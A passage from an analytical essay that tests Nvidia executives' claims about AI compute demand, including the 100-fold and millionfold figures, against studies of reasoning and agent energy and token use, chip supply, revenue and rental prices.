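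Nvidia defended the longer depreciation schedules. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Says Its 6-Year Old A100 Chips Are Running At Full Tilt* (2025) reports that Kress told analysts that A100 chips shipped six years earlier were still fully in use. Nvidia released the A100 in 2020, so the chips were closer to five and a half years old. In a memo to analysts, quoted in Webull's *How Fast Does an AI Chip Depreciate*, the company said its customers depreciate GPUs over four to six years based on "real-world longevity ...". Burry stood by his analysis, according to The American Bazaar.

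High utilization does not prove that a chip is worth much, because its owner can keep it busy by renting it out cheaply. Huang himself had joked in the GTC keynote that once Blackwell was shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away". Nvidia's message to buyers that each new generation makes the last one obsolete is hard to reconcile with its message to investors that old chips hold their value.

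Rental prices are a better test, and by autumn 2026 they favored Nvidia. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, found that rental prices for older chips counted against Burry's argument. A shortage can reconcile this with Huang's joke. Customers will rent any chip that works while computing power is scarce, but when supply catches up, the old chips should lose value first because they use the most electricity per token. The chips' long life therefore depends on demand growing quickly, and rents in 2026 cannot guarantee that demand will still be doing so in 2028.

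### Whether compute brings revenue

By February 2026 the hyperscalers' capital spending was approaching $700 billion a year. When analysts asked Huang whether customers could keep this up, he replied that "compute is revenues". According to *What AI bubble?* (Gerut, 2026), he argued that cloud companies cannot generate tokens without compute or increase their revenue without tokens. Huang added that businesses everywhere had begun to find agents useful.

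This shows that AI companies need compute to earn money, but not that buying compute is enough. Huang's equation holds only for tokens that someone pays for. DeepSeek disclosed that one day's tokens would have brought in $562,027 at R1's full price, a profit of 545% on the cost of the chips. But ThePrint's *China’s DeepSeek claims theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545% per day* quotes the company's warning that actual revenue was "substantially lower". DeepSeek gave most of its services away, charged less for V3 and offered discounts at night. Richard Jarc, an analyst whom Roytburg cites, argues that even demand for older chips is partly artificial, because a few companies use investors' money to subsidize their users.

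Both sides held their positions in autumn 2026. Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's business with large data centers, said in October that AI factories are "not cost" but "appreciating, revenue-generating" assets (Gayton, 2026, *Nvidia links AI factory economics to inference and efficiency*). Nvidia had claimed less in its memo, where it said that chips lose value slowly. In November, after Huang had left the company, *Michael Burry Says Nvidia Has Bigger Problems Than Jensen Huang* (Duprey, 2026) reported that Burry still saw the main danger in how Nvidia's customers account for their chips. Days later, Nvidia held its first earnings call without Huang (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*) and announced that its data center revenue had more than doubled in a year. Those sales show that customers were still buying chips, but Burry's objection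 concerns how much the chips will earn for customers after they buy them.

### The seller's interest

Huang was describing the need for a product his company sells. Gerut notes that part of the hyperscalers' spending goes to Nvidia, and Huang's speeches could move its share price. Fortune attributes a one-day gain of $250 billion in Nvidia's market value to a speech he gave in autumn 2025.

Burry also accused Nvidia of "circular financing", in which a supplier invests in businesses that then buy its products. Orders paid for with Nvidia's own money would be weaker evidence of demand. Nvidia replied in its memo that its investments are a small fraction of its revenue and that AI startups raise most of their capital elsewhere. If so, the arrangement cannot account for most of its sales, although it could still matter for particular customers.

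Nvidia's conflict of interest does not make the claim false, and the company knows more than almost anyone about what AI companies plan to buy and how their models run. But the conflict is a reason to expect any errors to overstate the need for compute. Huang's version fits that expectation, since it leaves out the "can" that Briski and Kress include in theirs.

Many of the others in the dispute have interests too. Nadella's company sells cloud computing, and Tsai's competes with American AI companies. Jim Morrow, a fund manager who told Roytburg that Burry was "spot on", owned no technology shares and stood to gain if they fell. Discounting everyone with a stake would leave few sources, so it makes more sense to ask which parts of the claim can be checked independently. DeepSeek does not sell Nvidia's chips, and its published token counts confirm that reasoning takes many more tokens. Nvidia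 is the only source for the 150-fold compute ratio in the wedding demonstration and for the earlier forecast that demand had supposedly exceeded 100 times over.

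## What has been measured since, and Huang's larger claim of March 2026

When Huang spoke at GTC in 2025, the best independent evidence on reasoning was DeepSeek's token counts for competition mathematics. Researchers have since tested many more reasoning models and begun to measure agents. They have found that these systems use from a few times to more than a thousand times as much compute as a one-shot answer, depending mostly on the task.

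### Reasoning models

The broadest comparison comes from AI Energy Score, a project led by Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, and Boris Gamazaychikov of Salesforce. The researchers gave 40 freely available models the same 1,000 prompts, from sports trivia to complex math problems, and recorded how much electricity the computers used. *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff* (Metz and Bass, 2025) reports that models that reasoned used 30 times as much energy on average as models that could not reason or had reasoning switched off. A version published a day earlier, Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025), gave the average as 100 times, so some readers will have seen an apparent confirmation of Huang's figure.

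Some individual models did exceed 100 times. A slimmed-down version of R1 used 50 watt-hours for all the prompts with reasoning off and 7,626 with it on, about 150 times as much. One of Microsoft's Phi-4 models went from about 18 watt-hours to 9,462, more than 500 times as much. At the other extreme, OpenAI's largest open model used only 1.6 times as much energy on its "high" reasoning setting as on "low", though it was reasoning in both cases.

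The very high ratios are probably due largely to how little the models wrote when they did not reason. If a model names a Super Bowl winner in five words, almost any amount of reasoning will produce a high ratio. *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) cites another test in which Phi-4-reasoning-plus generated 6,780 tokens and the ordinary Phi-4 generated 378, a ratio of only about 18. It also cites an estimate that generating 15 times as many tokens takes about 13 times as much energy per query, so the token and energy ratios are usually close.

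### Agents

Agents call the model repeatedly. *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested several agent designs on question answering, online shopping, mathematics and programming. On average, tool-using agents made 9.2 times as many model calls as a method that reasons in a single call. The most demanding design, LATS, explores a tree of possible next steps and made 71 calls per request.

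The researchers then measured the GPU energy that agents used on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and compared it with ordinary chat replies from the same model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. A chat reply took 2.55 watt-hours. LATS took 158 watt-hours per question, 62 times as much. Reflexion, an agent that reviews its failed attempts and tries again, took 348 watt-hours, 137 times as much as a chat reply. With a much smaller Llama model, the ratios were 72 for LATS and 131 for Reflexion.

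These results come closer to Huang's figure than any others, but Kim and colleagues obtained them by choosing the most accurate setting for each agent, regardless of how much computation it took. The last gains in accuracy took far more computation than earlier ones. Reflexion, for example, gained four points early on with about nine more seconds of work, but a later gain of the same size took about 270 more seconds. The energy figures also leave out batching, which any commercial service would use.

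When the researchers served many users at once, using the small model and a simpler agent called ReAct, the difference was much smaller. The system could handle 6.4 chat requests a second, 2.6 agent requests on HotpotQA, or 1.2 in the shopping test. An agent request therefore used about 2.5 to 5 times as much of the machine's capacity as a chat request. The same paper supports both a ratio of about 100 and a ratio below 10, for agents that differ mainly in how much work they do on each task.

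Coding agents go well past the claimed factor of 100, at least in tokens. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight leading models attempt 500 real software problems four times each. On average, a problem took 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code and 3,500 times as many as a short reasoning problem answered in one turn. Longer projects use even more tokens. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports that the first runs on SWE-Marathon, a test of extended programming work, averaged 27.2 million tokens.

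Most of those tokens are text that the model reads again and again. As *FlowPlan* (2026) explains, every call receives the whole conversation so far, including the files the agent has opened and the results of its tests. Suppose an agent makes 30 calls and each adds 2,000 tokens. The conversation ends at 60,000 tokens, but the model has read

2,000 + 4,000 + … + 60,000 = 930,000 tokens.

Providers avoid much of the repeated work by caching, or storing, the intermediate results for text the model has already read. Bai and colleagues examined the costs of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that cached text was the largest category at every stage of the task. A 1,200-fold difference in tokens therefore implies a much smaller difference in compute, although the researchers did not measure how much smaller.

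Agents also waste some of the tokens. Two runs by the same model on the same problem could differ in token use by up to 30 times, and accuracy peaked at a moderate level of use. In the runs that used the most tokens, the model often opened and edited the same files repeatedly. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used about two million more tokens on problems that no model solved than on problems that all of them solved. GPT-5 used over 1.5 million fewer tokens per problem than Kimi K2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Better agents could therefore cut the compute per task considerably, although longer tasks could raise it.

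Researchers have typically measured a figure between 10 and 30 times for reasoning alone, and 100 times is toward the upper end of their results. Agents have no typical figure yet because their tasks differ so much, from a simple search to a day of programming.

### The average request

How much these tasks raise the average depends on how common they are. Microsoft researchers addressed this in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a study of large-scale services. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues estimate that a typical query to a leading model takes 0.31 watt-hours, and that long reasoning and agentic queries take more than ten times as much. They attribute the difference to long queries generating more tokens and to chips serving fewer of them at once. Speed and batching, which Huang included in his second factor of ten, therefore matter in practice,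 but in this estimate the two effects together raise energy use by little more than a factor of ten.

If one query in ten is long and uses, for example, 13 times as much energy as a short one, total energy use is 0.9 + 0.1 × 13 = 2.2 times what it would be if every query were short. Oviedo and colleagues also estimate that recent improvements in models, software and chips could together cut energy use by a factor of 8 to 20, which would more than offset that increase. Microsoft has an interest in making AI's electricity use look manageable, but it can also see more of how a large service runs than outsiders can.

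### How many tokens the world uses

Total token use has grown much faster than the number of tokens in the average request. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, cites Google's statement that it was handling 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products. It also cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers together were handling 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Both totals had been growing roughly tenfold a year.

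At that rate, the world used about 15 times as many tokens in May 2026 as when Huang gave his GTC speech 14 months earlier, and would use 100 times as many in March 2027, so a hundredfold rise within two years of the speech is quite possible. Some groups' use is growing faster. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the value of the coding-agent use by OpenAI's own researchers had recently been doubling about every month, which would multiply it by 100 in less than seven months. But these researchers work at a company that makes the agents, and few other people can spend as freely.

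Growth in tokens is a poor guide to growth in compute, however. Much of Google's total probably comes from the summaries it puts above search results, which a small model can generate with a fraction of the compute per token that a leading model needs. The totals also combine input and output tokens. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the average query has about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens. Input takes less chip time per token than output, and less still if it is cached. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, caching let the same machine handle 5.6 times as many agent requests.

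Long prompts have the opposite effect. Epoch AI calculated how fast all the Blackwell chips installed by the end of 2025 could run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. If each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the chips could generate about 20 billion output tokens a second. With 25,000 tokens of input, which is typical of coding agents, the figure falls to 6 billion, and with 128,000 it falls to 500 million. An output token can take 40 times as much chip time in a long agent session as in a short conversation.

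*Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) compared three coding systems and found that the one that used the fewest tokens used the most energy. Estimates of how much compute the world needs therefore have to account for the chips as well as the tokens.

### The millionfold claim

At GTC on 16 March 2026, Huang replaced his hundredfold claim with a much larger one. He described three steps since 2022. ChatGPT could generate text, OpenAI's o1 could reason, and Anthropic's Claude Code could read files, write programs, test them and try again. According to the transcript published by Nvidia (2026), he said the computation needed for the work had risen 10,000-fold in two years and that usage had "probably" risen 100-fold:

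10,000 × 100 = 1,000,000.

Huang therefore believed that demand for computing had grown a millionfold in the same two years. He presented this partly as an impression, "the feeling that we all have", which he said OpenAI and Anthropic shared. In its live coverage, Nvidia (2026) dated the increase more vaguely, to "over the last few years".

He did not explain the 10,000 figure. *At GTC 2026, Jensen Huang declared*, a post on the developer site DEV, interprets it as 100 for reasoning multiplied by 100 for agents. Some tasks do increase token use that much. A 27-million-token programming project uses about 54,000 times as many tokens as a 500-token chat answer. But Bai and colleagues found that coding problems used on average 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation, mostly cheap cached input, and few requests are for an agent to solve a coding problem.

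The second factor has better support if usage is measured in tokens. According to the DEV post, Google's monthly token volume grew about 134-fold from 2024 to late 2025. But multiplying that growth by Huang's first factor, as in the post, counts the increase in task size twice, because the token volume already includes the longer answers and repeated reading that make each task bigger. The token growth should be multiplied only by the change in compute per token, and nobody has suggested that this rose 10,000-fold.

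The multiplication is valid only if usage means the number of tasks and the average task needs 10,000 times as much computation as in 2024. If only one task in 1,000 grew that much and the others stayed the same, the average task would need 11 times as much. With 100 times as many tasks, total computation would then rise 1,100-fold, about a thousandth of the increase Huang described.

### What the chips could supply

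The number of chips puts a ceiling on the computation that anyone can have carried out. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or about 11-fold in two years. New chips also handle agents' long prompts better than old ones do. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Two years at the faster rate would give

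4.6 × 4.6 ≈ 21 times.

Some of the growth in inference could have come from chips previously used to train models. If inference had gone from a tenth of all capacity in 2024 to all of it in 2026, a more extreme shift than the actual one, a 21-fold rise would become a 210-fold one. Nvidia's own tests leave a similar gap. Nvidia says that on recorded sessions of coding agents, its GB300 system produces up to 15 times as many tokens per megawatt as the older H200 with one DeepSeek model, and up to 80 times as many with a larger Kimi model. If every data center had achieved the 80-fold gain and the industry had also tripled its electricity supply, output would have risen 240-fold.

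The computation that AI companies carried out therefore cannot have risen anywhere near a millionfold. The claim could still be true if "demand" means something other than computation carried out.

It could mean the computation that customers wanted to buy. But if supply had met demand in 2024 and then grown 21-fold while demand grew a millionfold, the world's chips would have met only about 1/48,000 of demand by 2026. It could also mean the computation people would use if it were free and unlimited, but that amount has no obvious upper limit and is little help in predicting how many chips a company can sell. Or Huang could have been thinking mainly of agents. Hardly anyone used a coding agent in early 2024, and a product that goes from ten users to ten million has grown a millionfold without necessarily needing many of the world's chips.

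Huang's dollar forecast was far more modest. He had previously reported $500 billion in orders and other demand he considered very likely, for Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, through 2026. He now saw "at least $1 trillion" through 2027, which Nvidia described as revenue from 2025 through 2027. Spread evenly over those three years, that is about $333 billion a year, or about 2.6 times the company's revenue for the year to January 2025.

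Sales since then make the trillion look realistic. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $39.3 billion, reported in February 2025, to $115.8 billion, reported by the news agency Xinhua in November 2026. Four quarters at the latest rate would bring in $463 billion. Revenue nearly tripled over those seven quarters, and the amount of computing power sold grew faster because each dollar now buys more of it. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or about fivefold over seven quarters.

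The largest AI developers are expanding at a similar pace. Epoch AI cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Huang said these companies shared his feeling about a millionfold rise, and they have strong reasons to buy as much compute as they can use and pay for.

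### Scarce chips and rising rents

Huang's best evidence that demand was exceeding supply was the rental market. He told the GTC audience that spot prices, the rates for chips rented at short notice, were "skyrocketing" and that "you couldn't find a GPU if you tried". He also said that cloud companies were charging more for Ampere chips, which Nvidia had begun shipping about six years earlier. He gave no figures, but the rents that were evidence against Burry's argument about depreciation in autumn 2026 also support Huang's claim.

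There were signs of a shortage on the customers' side too. By May 2026 Anthropic had lowered its usage limits at peak hours and was rewarding customers for working at other times. Epoch AI thought a "compute crunch" was near or had already begun, because token use was growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to serve a model of a given size was growing only 3.4-fold. It called these estimates highly uncertain, partly because smaller models keep taking over work that used to need large ones.

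Epoch AI's calculations also suggest that the shortage came more from particular kinds of work than from the total number of tokens. The Blackwell chips installed at the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could have handled all 5 billion tokens a second from a model as large as Kimi K2.6 if the prompts were short or of medium length. They would have struggled if every software developer who uses AI daily had used it as heavily as employees of Meta or Apple, with very long prompts. Companies also need chips for training and enough capacity for the busiest hour of the day.

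A shortage shows that customers want more than they can get at current prices, but the gap can be small. When nobody can add chips quickly, a company that needs 10% more capacity than it has may bid rents up sharply. By contrast, if doubling the price of computation halved the amount customers wanted, rents would have to rise 48,000-fold to balance a millionfold increase in demand with a 21-fold increase in supply. No one has reported such a rise, and the tenfold yearly growth in tokens was possible only because most users could still get computation at a price they were willing to pay.
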